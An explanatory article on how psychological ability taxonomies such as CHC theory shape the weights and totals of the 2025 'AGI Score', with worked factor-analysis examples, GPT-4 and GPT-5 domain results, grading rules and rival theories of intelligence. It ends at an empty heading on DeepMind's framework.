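# Human Ability Taxonomies as Weighting Schemes for Defining AGI

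## Factor analysis, CHC theory and the idea of an AGI score

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system with roughly the breadth of human ability. Researchers disagree about how much breadth that is and how to measure it. One approach is to take a list of mental abilities from psychology, called a taxonomy, test an AI system on each ability and add up the results. The best-known taxonomy is the Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory, which arranges human abilities in three levels with general intelligence at the top.

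*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) bases its "AGI Score" on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory of human cognitive abilities. It defines AGI as an AI that at least matches a well-educated adult in both the breadth and the depth of its mental skills. The score gives equal weight to ten areas of ability, and comes to 27% for OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and 57% for its GPT-5 (2025). These totals reflect a weighting scheme as well as measured performance, because somebody had to decide which abilities to include and how much each counts. The list of abilities comes from applying factor analysis, a statistical method, to a century of human test results.

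### From correlations to factors

Suppose a thousand people sit four tests. Two are verbal, one of vocabulary and one of reading. In the other two, people imagine folding a sheet of paper or turning a block around. For each pair of tests one can work out a correlation, a number that is 1 when the two sets of scores rise and fall in perfect step and 0 when they show no such tendency. The figures here are invented:

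| | Vocabulary | Reading | Paper folding | Block rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Reading | 0.64 | 1 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Paper folding | 0.32 | 0.32 | 1 | 0.64 |
| Block rotation | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 1 |

Factor analysis explains a table like this with a few underlying dimensions, called factors. It treats a person's score on a test as their standing on a factor multiplied by a number called the loading, plus a remainder specific to that test. When all scores are on a standard scale, the loading is the correlation between the test and the factor. If the four tests shared only one factor, the correlation between any two would be the product of their loadings.

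If a single factor explained all the correlations, the vocabulary–reading correlation times the folding–rotation correlation would equal the vocabulary–folding correlation times the reading–rotation correlation, because each product contains the same four loadings. The first product is 0.64 × 0.64, or about 0.41, and the second is 0.32 × 0.32, or about 0.10, so one factor is not enough.

Two factors can account for the whole table. If the verbal tests load 0.8 on one factor, the spatial tests load 0.8 on the other, and the two factors correlate at 0.5, then tests of the same kind should correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and tests of different kinds at 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.32, as they do in the table. The calculation gives only the loadings, and the analyst names the factors "verbal" and "spatial" after seeing which tests load on each.

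The arithmetic also leaves open which two factors to use. Another pair reproduces the table just as well. All four tests load 0.69 on the first factor. On the second, which is uncorrelated with the first, the verbal tests load +0.40 and the spatial tests −0.40. Statisticians call the move from one solution to the other rotation, because it amounts to turning the axes within the same space. Analysts commonly prefer the version in which each test loads on as few factors as possible, a rule that the American psychologist Louis Thurstone introduced in the 1930s as "simple structure". This rule makes the factors easy to name but does not improve the fit to the data.

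Real test batteries contain dozens of tests, and no small set of factors reproduces their correlations exactly. Software finds the closest fit, and the analyst decides how many factors to keep. The usual rules for deciding do not always give the same number.

### The general factor

Every correlation in the invented table is positive, as are those between real cognitive tests. People who do well on one test tend to do well on the others, which psychologists call the positive manifold. The English psychologist Charles Spearman reported this pattern in 1904, using boys' results in four school subjects and measures of their musical talent and ability to tell tones apart. His correlations ranged from 0.83, between Classics and French, down to 0.40, between telling tones apart and musical talent. Spearman attributed the pattern to a "common fundamental Function" at work in all intellectual activity.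 Psychologists now call it the general factor, or *g*.

In the four-test example, the two factors correlate at 0.5, and a higher factor, *g*, can explain that correlation. If both factors load equally on *g*, each loading must be the square root of 0.5, or about 0.71. (With only two factors, equal loadings are an assumption; with three or more, the correlations among them can determine each loading separately.) Vocabulary loads 0.8 on the verbal factor, so its correlation with *g*, called its *g*-loading, is 0.8 × 0.71, or about 0.57. Squaring that loading gives the share of the variation in people's vocabulary scores that *g* accounts for, which is 32%. The part of verbal ability that is independent of *g* accounts for another 32%, and the remaining 36% is either specific to the vocabulary test or measurement error.

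Tests vary considerably in their *g*-loadings. In *Carroll's Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years*, McGrew (2023) analysed 46 tests taken by 1,618 people aged 14 to 19. The loadings ranged from 0.25 to 0.86, and about three quarters of the tests had loadings of 0.50 or above. According to Kyllonen's OECD chapter, *Taxonomy of cognitive abilities and measures for assessing artificial intelligence*, *g* explains 30–70% of the variation between people on any one test.

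Spearman also noticed that *g* did not account for everything that tests had in common. In a real four-test case, he compared two Latin exercises with two French ones. The Latin pair correlated at 0.66, the French pair at 0.71, and Latin with French at only 0.59 on average. After correcting for measurement error, he concluded that 74% of what the Latin exercises had in common was shared with the French ones, and the other 26% was specific to each language. This is the same pattern as in the invented table, but much weaker.

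It is still unclear why the manifold exists. Spearman's successors have often treated *g* as a real property of the mind that affects performance on every test. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) describes two rival explanations. On the sampling account, which goes back to the 1910s, each test draws on many small mental processes, and any two tests share some of them, so scores correlate even if no single process is common to all tests. On the mutualism account, which van der Maas and others developed, abilities help one another grow. For example, language helps a child think, which in turn helps the child learn language.

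The mutualism model is a set of equations in which each ability grows towards its own limit and is boosted by the others as they grow. The limits are uncorrelated across abilities, so the model contains no common cause, but it still produces positive correlations between abilities. If all the boosts are equally strong, it implies exactly the same covariances as a one-factor model with equal loadings. The correlations alone therefore can't show whether *g* is a common cause, like the temperature behind a set of thermometer readings, or only a summary, like an economic index of many companies' activity. Van der Maas and colleagues also stress that a general factor in people's scores does not imply a general-intelligence module in the brain.

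### How CHC theory came about

Thurstone gave a broader range of tests to college students and in 1938 reported a set of narrower factors, including number facility, spatial visualisation and perceptual speed. These results seemed to conflict with Spearman's theory. Later researchers reconciled the two accounts with hierarchical models, in which a score can depend on a general factor, a group factor and something specific to the test.

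Raymond Cattell, who had worked with Spearman, divided *g* into two abilities. Fluid ability is reasoning about unfamiliar problems, and crystallised ability is the knowledge people acquire from schooling and culture. The two correlate highly, but fluid ability peaks at an earlier age, which is a reason to treat them as separate. Cattell and John Horn published a joint account in 1966, and the theory continued to expand. By Kyllonen's count, it eventually had eight broad abilities, including short-term memory and visual processing, with some 80 narrower ones beneath them.

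Then came John Carroll's *Human Cognitive Abilities* (1993), a reanalysis of more than 460 datasets from over seventy years of research. Carroll sorted the factors into three levels, or strata:

- Narrow abilities form the base. Induction is one, the skill of finding the rule behind a series of numbers or figures.
- Broad abilities come next. Carroll had eight, each covering between 4 and 14 narrow ones. Fluid intelligence, for instance, takes in induction, step-by-step deduction, quantitative reasoning and speed of reasoning.
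- *g* stands alone at the top.

Horn's comparison of Carroll's achievement to Mendeleev's periodic table is generous. Carroll had to decide which factors from hundreds of separate studies represented the same ability, and according to Kyllonen he relied mainly on informed but subjective judgement about how much their content overlapped.

Kevin McGrew, an American test developer who worked with both Horn and Carroll, proposed a combined framework in 1997. It got its name two years later, when one publisher was revising two intelligence tests, the Woodcock–Johnson and the Stanford–Binet, and the teams needed a common term for the model behind them. Richard Woodcock got Horn and Carroll to agree to "Cattell–Horn–Carroll". McGrew likens the result to an arranged marriage because the two men never fully agreed. Their biggest disagreement was over *g*, which Carroll put at the top and Horn thought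 was a statistical abstraction. Later versions have added broad abilities to the middle level, and the review *Giftedness* mentions one with 16. McGrew also co-authored the AGI Score.

CHC theory developed alongside intelligence tests. It describes how people differ and helps psychologists design and interpret tests of those differences. According to McGrew, it became the foundation of most major intelligence tests given to one person at a time. School psychologists use it to identify a pupil's strengths and weaknesses. Carroll's aims were somewhat broader. *Human Cognitive Abilities* says a good theory should offer hypotheses about where the differences come from, but the subject is still how people differ. If everyone in a sample could do something equally well, their scores would not vary, so the scores could not correlate with others and no factor would appear, however much the skill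 mattered.

Scores on such tests are relative in the same way. An IQ of 100 is the average of an adult population, and 15 points make one standard deviation, the usual unit of spread. A pupil's score measures where the pupil stands among other people, not what fraction of human ability the pupil has.

### From a list of abilities to a score

In *AI Evaluation*, the written version of a September 2014 lecture, Hernández-Orallo (2016) presented the CHC hierarchy and asked whether the same list of abilities could describe a machine. AI researchers knew how to evaluate systems on specific tasks, such as playing chess or translating a text, but work on evaluating broad abilities had barely begun. Few people had needed it, because general systems were scarce. It was also harder in principle. A task can simply be set and marked, but an ability is a construct that somebody has to define before finding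 exercises that really require it.

General systems are no longer scarce, but the problem of definition has not gone away. Anyone who gets past it and wants a single number will probably write down something like this:

S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ, or more briefly S = Σ wᵢsᵢ

Here sᵢ is the system's result in domain i, as a percentage of the maximum, and wᵢ is that domain's weight. The weights add up to 1. The AGI Score has ten domains, each with a weight of 0.1.

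Hernández-Orallo gives the same formula for AI tests in general, but the weights are probabilities, one for each task in the test. For a delivery robot, these could be estimated by counting how often it meets stairs or closed doors. Nobody has such a count for the tasks that call for general intelligence, so the weights in an AGI score need some other justification. Factor analysis does not automatically provide one, because a loading describes how closely a test follows a factor among the people who took it, and choosing a weight means deciding how much a domain should matter.

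The weights are only one of the choices that determine S. An imaginary system that gets 90% on both verbal tests from the earlier example and 30% on both spatial ones has a total of 60% if verbal and spatial are two equally weighted domains.

The total depends on which abilities are included and how they are grouped. Adding hearing, in which this system scores zero, lowers the total to 40%. Leaving hearing out but counting vocabulary and reading as separate domains alongside the spatial one raises the original total to 70%. In both cases, the system's answers on the original four tests stay the same.

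Whoever designs the score must also decide what level of performance counts as 100%. Suppose 100% in the spatial domain was set at a trained engineer's score, and the examiner lowers it to that of an ordinary adult who gets half as many items right. The system's 30% becomes 60%, and its total with the original two domains becomes 75%. This choice also determines whether the domains are on comparable scales. Hernández-Orallo gives an extreme example in which one problem is marked from 0 to 1 and another from 0 to 10,000. In a simple average, the second problem would determine almost all of the result.

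Changing the weights also changes the total. Under the engineer's standard, if the spatial domain counts twice as much as the verbal one, the system scores 50%.

Finally, the score need not be an average. Hernández-Orallo lists the worst and best results as alternatives, which for this system would be 30% and 90%. A large vocabulary can make up for poor spatial ability in an average, but not if the score is the worst result.

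## How the 2025 AGI Score is computed

The AGI Score runs from 0 to 100, and Hendrycks and colleagues treat 100 as AGI. Each domain is worth ten points, divided among several smaller tests. To score a system, a grader gives it the tests, compares each result with a pass mark and adds up the points. The score therefore depends heavily on each test's points and pass mark.

The "well-educated adult" in the definition is a single person, so a system does not need the combined knowledge of every expert. But the standard is higher than a university degree. Hendrycks and colleagues say a score of 100 represents a "highly proficient" individual who has mastered everything on the list, from multivariable calculus to telling which of two chords clashes. They leave out motor skills and touch because they want to measure mental rather than physical abilities. They also leave out economic value, noting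 that the iPhone can generate billions without being generally intelligent.

### The ten domains

The table lists the one or more broad abilities in CHC theory that each domain is related to, the points available for each subtest, and the results for two OpenAI models. Hendrycks and colleagues report the results as percentages of the points available across all domains, so "7%" for GPT-5 in reasoning means seven of the ten available points, or a domain score of 70%.

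| Domain | Related CHC broad abilities | Subtests and their points | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Comprehension-knowledge; domain-specific knowledge | Common sense 2, science 2, social science 2, history 2, culture 2 | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Reading and writing | Letters and words 1, reading comprehension 3, writing 3, English usage 3 | 6 | 10 |
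| Mathematics | Quantitative knowledge | Arithmetic 2, algebra 2, geometry 2, probability 2, calculus 2 | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Fluid reasoning | Deduction 2, induction 4, theory of mind 2, planning 1, adaptation 1 | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Working memory capacity | Textual 2, auditory 2, visual 4, cross-modal 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Long-term storage | Associative 4, meaningful 3, verbatim 3 | 0 | 0 |
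| Long-term memory retrieval | Retrieval fluency | Fluency 6, avoiding hallucinations 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Visual processing | Perception 4, generating images and video 3, visual reasoning 2, spatial scanning 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Auditory processing | Phonetic coding 1, speech recognition 4, voice 3, rhythm 1, musical judgement 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Processing speed; reaction and decision speed; to a lesser extent psychomotor speed | Ten tests at 1 each | 3 | 3 |
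| Total | | 100 | 27 | 57 |

Cross-modal memory links information from different senses, such as a picture and a word. Phonetic coding is the ability to hear and separate speech sounds. The ten speed tests cover searching, comparing items side by side, reading, writing, simple arithmetic, reacting to one signal, reacting to one of several, spotting small differences, judging which of two things is larger or comes first, and moving a mouse pointer.

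Eight of the domains each correspond to one CHC broad ability, while general knowledge combines two and speed combines three. The match is looser for subtests. Hendrycks and colleagues link most of them to a narrow CHC ability; reading speed, for example, is close to the CHC ability of the same name. But they name no counterpart for theory of mind, planning, adaptation, voice or hallucinations, which are worth 11 points in total. The hallucination test is included because language models produce false claims, and does not come from factor analysis of people's scores.

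Image generation is another adaptation. Hendrycks and colleagues connect it to the narrow ability "imagery" and include it as an indirect measure of imagination. They acknowledge that an AI computes a picture directly, while a person imagines something simple and often needs tools to express anything complicated.

Hendrycks and colleagues weight the domains equally to cover a broad range of abilities and because they do not know which abilities matter most in an AI system. Weights within domains are not all equal. Speech recognition and induction each get 4 points, while quick use of a mouse pointer and planning each get 1. Visual working memory gets 4 points, and textual and auditory working memory get 2 each, partly because the reading and hearing domains already test some memory for text and sound. Hendrycks and colleagues give no reason for most of the other allocations within domains.

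### One domain from subtest to total

GPT-5's 7 points for on-the-spot reasoning came from five subtests:

- Deduction is worth 2 points. A typical puzzle gives a few statements about a group of friends and asks which of them comes from Shanghai and has a master's degree. A system that gets 86% on LogiQA 2.0, a set of such puzzles, matches human performance and can earn both points. GPT-5 got 2.
- Induction is worth 4. The test is Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which the test-taker works out the rule behind a grid of patterns and picks the missing piece. The system sees the puzzles as images for up to 2 points and reads descriptions of them for up to 2 more. It gets nothing for a result below the 50th percentile of people, 1 point from the 50th and 2 from the 90th. GPT-5 got 2 in all.
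- Theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know or believe, is worth 2. One question is whether a shopper who picks up a closed can of mouldy crisps is likely to know about the mould. The system has to reach human level on two sets of questions, which means 87.5% on one and 85.4% on the other. GPT-5 got 2.
- Planning is worth 1. The system has to reach 90% on two benchmarks. In one it might plan a 14-day trip around fixed flight routes and a meeting with a friend, and the other is about stacking blocks. GPT-5 got 1.
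- Adaptation is worth 1. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, the test-taker sorts cards by a rule that nobody states, hears only "right" or "wrong", and has to notice when the rule changes. Fewer than 15 errors can earn the point. GPT-5 got 0.

The five reasoning subtest scores add up to 2 + 2 + 2 + 1 + 0 = 7. In the formula S = Σ wᵢsᵢ, reasoning has a domain score of 70% and a weight of 0.1, so it adds 7 points to the total. GPT-4 scored zero on all five subtests.

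GPT-5's 2 points for induction probably came from the written descriptions. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) reports that top models scored 15 to 40 points higher on these than on the images. They beat most people when given the descriptions but did worse than most when given the images. Khoja, who co-authored the AGI Score, and Hiscott suspect that the weakness is in vision rather than reasoning. They cite an engineer who enlarged the puzzles in ARC-AGI, a benchmark of visual rules, without changing their logic. The models' performance dropped sharply, although a person would hardly notice the difference.

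A system with poor vision may lose points in several domains. The visual processing domain tests vision directly, and so do parts of the reasoning, working memory and speed domains. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this overlap and say that complex tasks rarely draw on only one domain.

### Pass marks and partial credit

The total percentage rises in steps because each domain score, sᵢ, is a sum of points that a grader either awards or withholds. The formula doesn't show these individual points, and the rules for awarding them vary by subtest.

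Avoiding hallucinations is worth 4 points, with no partial credit. The system must answer SimpleQA, a set of very specific factual questions, without internet access and give false answers less than 5% of the time. According to Khoja and Hiscott, GPT-5 hallucinated on more than 30% of the questions. A successor that cut this to 6% would still get none of the 4 points, despite being far more reliable.

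To get the 2 points for visual reasoning, a system similarly has to score above 80% on each of five benchmarks, which cover spatial puzzles, mental rotation and folding, charts, physical situations and clock faces. Khoja and Hiscott report that on part of the spatial benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 43.8% in 2024 and GPT-5 scored 70.8% in 2025. People average 88.9%. The improvement didn't raise the total score because GPT-5 was still below 80%.

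In visual perception, a system gets 2 points for proficiency at one to four of five tasks and 4 points for proficiency at all five. The science subtest is more lenient. It gives 1 point each for physics, chemistry and biology, up to a maximum of 2, so a system can fail one subject and still get full marks. The pass mark in each subject is a 5, the top grade, on the Advanced Placement exams that American students take at the end of secondary school.

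A system also gets no extra credit for exceeding a pass mark. GPT-5 reads, writes and does simple arithmetic much faster than people, but it gets 1 point for each, the same as a system that only matched the average well-educated adult. It gets no points on the other seven speed tests. Several of these involve images or sound, which it processes slowly. The time a model spends "thinking" about a simple question also counts against it.

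### Grading by hand

Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks instead of providing a dataset or a program that computes the score. Anyone can read the descriptions, try the tasks on a system and judge whether it can do them, using the best tests available at the time.

Graders use existing benchmarks as supporting evidence. A system must score above 85% on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, for a grader to consider it proficient at recognising images, but that score alone is not enough. A score above 95% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, is enough to earn both arithmetic points unless the grader finds that the system has memorised the answers. Graders should check for memorisation by rewording questions or trying similar ones. Some subtests, including calculus and rhythm, have examples but no pass mark. To score natural speech, worth 2 points, the grader listens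 to the system and decides whether it sounds robotic.

The grader must also follow rules about test conditions. The system may use search tools for questions about current affairs, but not for tests of common sense or hallucinations. To test long-term storage, the grader presents material in one session and tests it in another, typically after "48 hours' worth of experiences". The system might have to match names to faces, retell a 3,000-word story or redraw a circuit diagram. Some tests take place a week later, such as checking whether the system still signs off a user's emails as the user asked. External tools are also banned in long-term storage tests, which matters because many products use long inputs or saved documents to make up for a model's lack of lasting memory.

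Task descriptions avoid the problems of a fixed set of questions, which goes out of date, leaks into training data and often covers only part of the ability it is supposed to measure. But two careful graders can arrive at different totals. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this and say that people can publish their own estimates and let others decide whether the grading is reasonable. An outsider can't reproduce every step, though. The two sets of Raven's puzzles behind the 4 induction points are private, which keeps them out of training data but also prevents other graders from using them.

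### From 27 to 57

GPT-5's total is 30 points higher than GPT-4's. Reasoning contributed 7 of these points, mathematics 6, hearing 6, reading and writing 4, vision 4, working memory 2 and general knowledge 1. The scores for speed and the two long-term memory domains did not change.

At least 12 of the 30 points came from adding images and sound. GPT-4 as tested could handle neither, so it scored zero on vision, hearing and the parts of working memory that depend on them. Adding them is a gain in breadth, which the score is meant to capture, but it is a different kind of progress from learning to solve logic puzzles.

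The first version of the paper gave GPT-5 a score of 58%. That figure still appears in the discussion section, although the abstract and summary table now give 57%, the sum of the ten domain results. Hendrycks and colleagues do not explain the correction or identify the entry that changed. A single small subtest, such as planning or rhythm, is worth one point, and many of these subtests depend on a grader's judgement, so a difference of a point or two between systems probably means very little.

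Hendrycks and colleagues describe their weights as "one of many possible configurations" and say that other schemes could be reasonable. They acknowledge that their knowledge tests sample only some subjects, that their examples are in English, and that the popular culture examples lean towards the United States. They also warn that adding up the domains can hide a serious failure. A system that scored zero on long-term memory storage could still score 90 overall, but it would have a form of amnesia that severely limited what it could do.

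*A Definition of AGI* recommends publishing the cognitive profile, meaning all ten domain scores, alongside the total. It describes GPT-5's profile as "jagged", with full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but none in long-term memory storage. The total of 57 doesn't show this variation. A system that scored 5.7 points in every domain would also total 57, but it would have very different uses from GPT-5.

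### Khoja's forecast

Khoja and Hiscott used the profile to ask how far away a high score might be. For each domain in which GPT-5 had lost points, they judged which of three sizes of advance would be needed: ordinary research and engineering, a breakthrough on the scale of the first reasoning models in 2024, or a shift as large as the arrival of pretrained Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models.

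They concluded that ordinary work would probably be enough for everything except long-term storage, which needed a breakthrough. Khoja then estimated a 50% chance that a company would publicly release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He gave no calculation for the dates.

The case for ordinary progress is strongest where scores were already climbing. On MindCube, a benchmark of spatial memory, GPT-4o scored 38.8% and GPT-5 scored 59.7%, although the pass mark is 90%. Hallucinations also looked manageable, because models from the AI company Anthropic produced far fewer than OpenAI's did. The case is much weaker for intuitive physics. On IntPhys 2, which tests whether a model can tell if the events in a video are physically possible, the best models did only slightly better than chance, and the pass mark is 85%. Khoja and Hiscott say only that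 general progress tends to improve many abilities at once. But only 2 points depend on that test, and a system can miss them and still score above 95.

A system that scores zero on long-term storage cannot score above 90 overall, so Khoja's forecast depends heavily on whether researchers find a way for models to keep learning after training. He and Hiscott call this the most uncertain of the gaps, but note that the leading companies were already working on it and had ideas close to existing methods, such as updating a model's weights while it works.

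### The score in late 2026

In August 2026, the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. The Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs, also runs an AI Dashboard, introduced in its *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, that uses the definition to track the industry's overall progress. But no one appears to have published all ten domain scores for a later model, and two models are too few to show a trend.

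The question of how newer systems would do became pressing in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, announced that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Neither defined AGI. In response, the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compared Astra's published results with tests that researchers have proposed over the decades, from Alan Turing's imitation game to recent benchmarks for AI agents. The society, which has its own conference and journal on AGI, found evidence on several dimensions of general intelligence and no direct evaluation of Astra on others. It also noted that no test for AGI is generally accepted.

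Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, is a co-author of the AGI Score, but he answered Huang with a different test, a list of ten tasks that he had drawn up with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. They regard success on eight of the ten as strong evidence of generality. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, by the market research firm Forrester, criticises Marcus for this answer and argues that several of the tasks require something closer to superintelligence. Forrester applied its own criteria and concluded that Astra just about qualified as AGI.

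Some of Astra's published results are less relevant to particular domains than they might seem. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics, but GPT-5 already had all 10 points for mathematics, so this result can't raise the total. OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid dynamics can't raise it either, also because the proof didn't come from Astra. The AGI Society notes that a stronger internal model generated the proposed proof, and OpenAI then used Astra to formalise and verify it. An AGI Score belongs to one system, so a grader can't combine the best results of several.

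Adaptation, where GPT-5 missed its single point, is more promising. Hendrycks and colleagues say that this subtest is related to ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules and goals the player must discover without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra's best score was 62.7% with the standard software, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep, and 99.9% with software that also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests. The games differ from the card-sorting test, but these results make it likely that Astra would pass it and earn the point.

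The other 2 missing points for induction depend on solving Raven's puzzles from images. A 2026 ranking of AI models by IQ on Voronoi, a site for data graphics, gives the vision version of GPT-5.4 Pro a score of 145, compared with 63 for GPT-4o's in the 2025 results. The 90th percentile for people is about 119. If GPT-5.4 Pro did as well on the private puzzles, it would earn both points. However, the ranking does not use those puzzles, and GPT-5.4 Pro is a different model from Astra.

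These results concern 3 of the 43 points that GPT-5 missed. Most of the other points are in memory, perception and speed, which Astra's headline benchmarks barely cover. OSWorld 2.0, on which Astra scored 72.6%, tests whether a system can complete tasks on a computer, while the AGI Score measures how fast it can move the pointer.

The best available evidence on long-term storage, the largest gap, is indirect. Forrester credits Astra with learning during the ARC-AGI-3 games but says that "the learning dies with the run." This is an analyst's interpretation of results from a benchmark built for another purpose, and nobody seems to have given Astra the storage tests themselves. If Astra failed all of them, its score could not exceed 90.

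## Choosing CHC theory over other lists of abilities

The AGI Score assigns 30 of its 100 points to knowledge, literacy and mathematics, and 2 to understanding other people. These weights come largely from CHC theory, and a different list of abilities would have produced different weights. Psychologists still argue about how many broad abilities people have and whether *g* exists. AI researchers have published two detailed alternatives, Google DeepMind's Cognitive Framework and a method called ADeLe, neither of which produces a total score.

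### The case for CHC theory

Hendrycks and colleagues call CHC theory "the most empirically validated model of human intelligence", citing the century of factor analysis behind it and its influence on almost all major intelligence tests.

CHC theory also comes with a large stock of tests that psychologists designed to isolate one ability at a time. Testing abilities separately is useful because an AI system can often make up for a missing ability with a strong one, as chatbots do when they rely on long inputs instead of lasting memory.

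Studies that combine several tests support the broad outline of CHC theory. *Beyond Individual Intelligence Tests* (Caemmerer, Keith and Reynolds, 2020) analysed six children's intelligence tests together and found that most subtests grouped roughly as the theory predicts. The evidence for a general factor, *g*, is wider. *Spearman's g Found in 31 Non-Western Nations* (Warne and Burningham, 2019) reanalysed 97 datasets and found a general factor in 94 of them. But that result supports the top of the CHC hierarchy, and the AGI Score takes its domains from the middle.

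Popularity with publishers is weaker evidence for the theory than it seems, because a publisher who writes subtests to match CHC abilities will tend to find those abilities in the results. Critics also say that CHC theory classifies abilities without explaining them, makes few predictions that could prove it wrong, and has become too closely tied to one product, the Woodcock–Johnson. McGrew co-authored recent editions of that test and also the AGI Score.

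Choosing CHC theory also doesn't settle which abilities to count. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito et al., 2026) uses the theory to help judge how closely an AI model resembles a human mind. It keeps five domains: quantitative knowledge, fluid reasoning, visual processing, language, and a combined domain for the senses and movement. The combined domain makes up half of the paper's generality score, so a system with full marks in the other four and none in that one gets 50%. The paper covers memory and speed in a separate comparison with human performance. The AGI Score gives memory and speed 40 points and leaves out touch and motor skills.

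### Disputes over broad abilities and *g*

Hendrycks and colleagues refer readers to Canivez and Youngstrom, among others, for the theory's limitations. In *Challenges to the Cattell–Horn–Carroll Theory* (2019), these two psychologists argue that many broad abilities have little support once *g* is removed. In the invented vocabulary example, *g* and the independent part of verbal ability each accounted for 32% of the variation in scores. In real intelligence tests, the independent part usually accounts for much less.

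The current Wechsler test for children, the WISC-V, reports five broad abilities. Canivez, Watkins and Dombrowski (2016) analysed its 16 subtests and found only four broad abilities, because visual–spatial ability and fluid reasoning merged into one. After they separated out *g*, most of the remaining factors explained little of the variation in scores, although processing speed explained more than the others. Dombrowski, McGill and Canivez (2017) similarly found four broad abilities in the cognitive part of the Woodcock–Johnson IV, which is supposed to measure seven.

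Whether reasoning and visual processing count as one ability or two changes their weight in an equally weighted score. The AGI Score counts them as two of its ten domains, worth 20 points together. As a single ability, they would be one of nine domains and worth about 11 points.

Defenders of CHC theory can reply that *g* affects test results through the broad abilities, so a broad ability may be important even if little of it is independent of *g*. Also, a machine may be strong in one ability and weak in another even if people rarely are. GPT-5 received full marks in mathematics and zero in long-term storage, which would be extraordinary in a person. The objection therefore weakens the claim that psychology has established exactly these ten domains more than it weakens the case for testing them separately.

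Carroll and Horn's disagreement over *g*, the general factor, concerns the total. Horn argued that abilities develop too differently to share one cause. For example, fluid reasoning declines through much of adulthood, while vocabulary is often preserved into old age. He also objected that the general factor changes depending on which tests are used to calculate it. Carroll responded in 2003 by analyzing data from the revised Woodcock–Johnson, and concluded that the evidence supported *g* and about ten broad abilities.

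Neither position justifies giving the ten domains equal weight in a total. If Horn was right, the total doesn't correspond to anything in the human mind, although it might still be a handy summary. If Carroll was right, a general ability, *g*, does exist, but a plain average is not the way to estimate it, because some abilities are much more closely related to *g* than others.

### Rival theories of human ability

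Wendy Johnson and Thomas Bouchard accept *g* but reject the division into fluid and crystallised ability. In *The Structure of Human Intelligence* (2005), they analysed 42 tests taken by 436 adults in a study of twins raised apart. They compared the Cattell–Horn model, Carroll's model and an older British one that divided abilities into verbal and perceptual. The British model fitted best, and they improved it by adding factors for memory and for image rotation, the ability to turn an object around in the mind. The resulting model has *g* at the top, with verbal, perceptual and image rotation as the three broad abilities below it. They later found the same structure in two much older datasets, of 46 and 60 tests.

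If an AGI score used those three abilities as equal domains, image rotation would be worth a third of the total. In the AGI Score, mental rotation is one part of a subtest worth 2 points. Johnson and Bouchard's result seriously challenges CHC theory as an account of how people differ, but it is hard to believe that rotating shapes is a third of what a general AI needs to do.

Howard Gardner, an American psychologist, proposed a list that makes more intuitive sense but has much less evidence behind it. *Frames of Mind* (1983) describes seven separate intelligences: linguistic, logical–mathematical, spatial, musical, bodily, interpersonal (understanding other people) and intrapersonal (understanding oneself). He later added an eighth for recognising plants, animals and other things in nature. To make the list, Gardner looked for abilities that brain damage could destroy or spare separately,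 that appeared in prodigies, and that had a plausible evolutionary history. He did not derive it from correlations between tests.

If the intelligences were separate, people's results in one should do little to predict their results in another. Visser, Ashton and Vernon (2006), in *Beyond g*, gave 200 adults two tests for each of the eight intelligences and found a large general factor. The linguistic, logical, spatial, naturalistic and interpersonal tests were all substantially related to it, while tests that also depended on the senses, movement or personality were less related. Gardner objected that such tests rely too heavily on language and logic to measure the other intelligences fairly. That may be true, but he had not supplied a better set of tests.

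If Gardner's eight intelligences were equally weighted domains in the AGI Score, music and understanding other people would each rise from 2 points to 12.5, and a chatbot would lose 12.5 points for having no body. Some of these changes may be attractive for other reasons, but the evidence for Gardner's theory is too weak to justify them.

Two other theories would change what the total means more than they would change the list of domains. If abilities help one another grow, as in the mutualism account of van der Maas and colleagues, the total is an index of many connected abilities, and its designer has to justify including each item. This account could also support giving more weight to abilities that help many others develop, such as language.

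Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway's *Process Overlap Theory* (2016) explains the correlations without assuming a single general ability. It proposes that each test draws on several mental processes. Some are specific to words or shapes, but almost every test also requires executive processes, such as holding a goal in mind and ignoring distractions. Scores correlate, on this account, because the tests share these executive processes.

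The theory includes a mathematical model of how processes combine. Strengths of the same kind can make up for each other, but a person has to get through every kind of process that an item requires. In a simplified version, the chance of success is a product:

P(success) = P(executive) × P(spatial)

If someone has a 50% chance of managing the executive part of a puzzle and a 90% chance of managing the spatial part, the chance of solving it is 45%. Perfect spatial ability would raise that only to 50%. Weak executive processes would limit performance almost everywhere, so an AGI score built on this theory would not simply add up the domains. It would also test executive processes more thoroughly than the AGI Score does. The AGI Score's closest subtests to these processes, outside the working memory domain, are planning and adaptation, worth 1 point each.

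### DeepMind's Cognitive Framework

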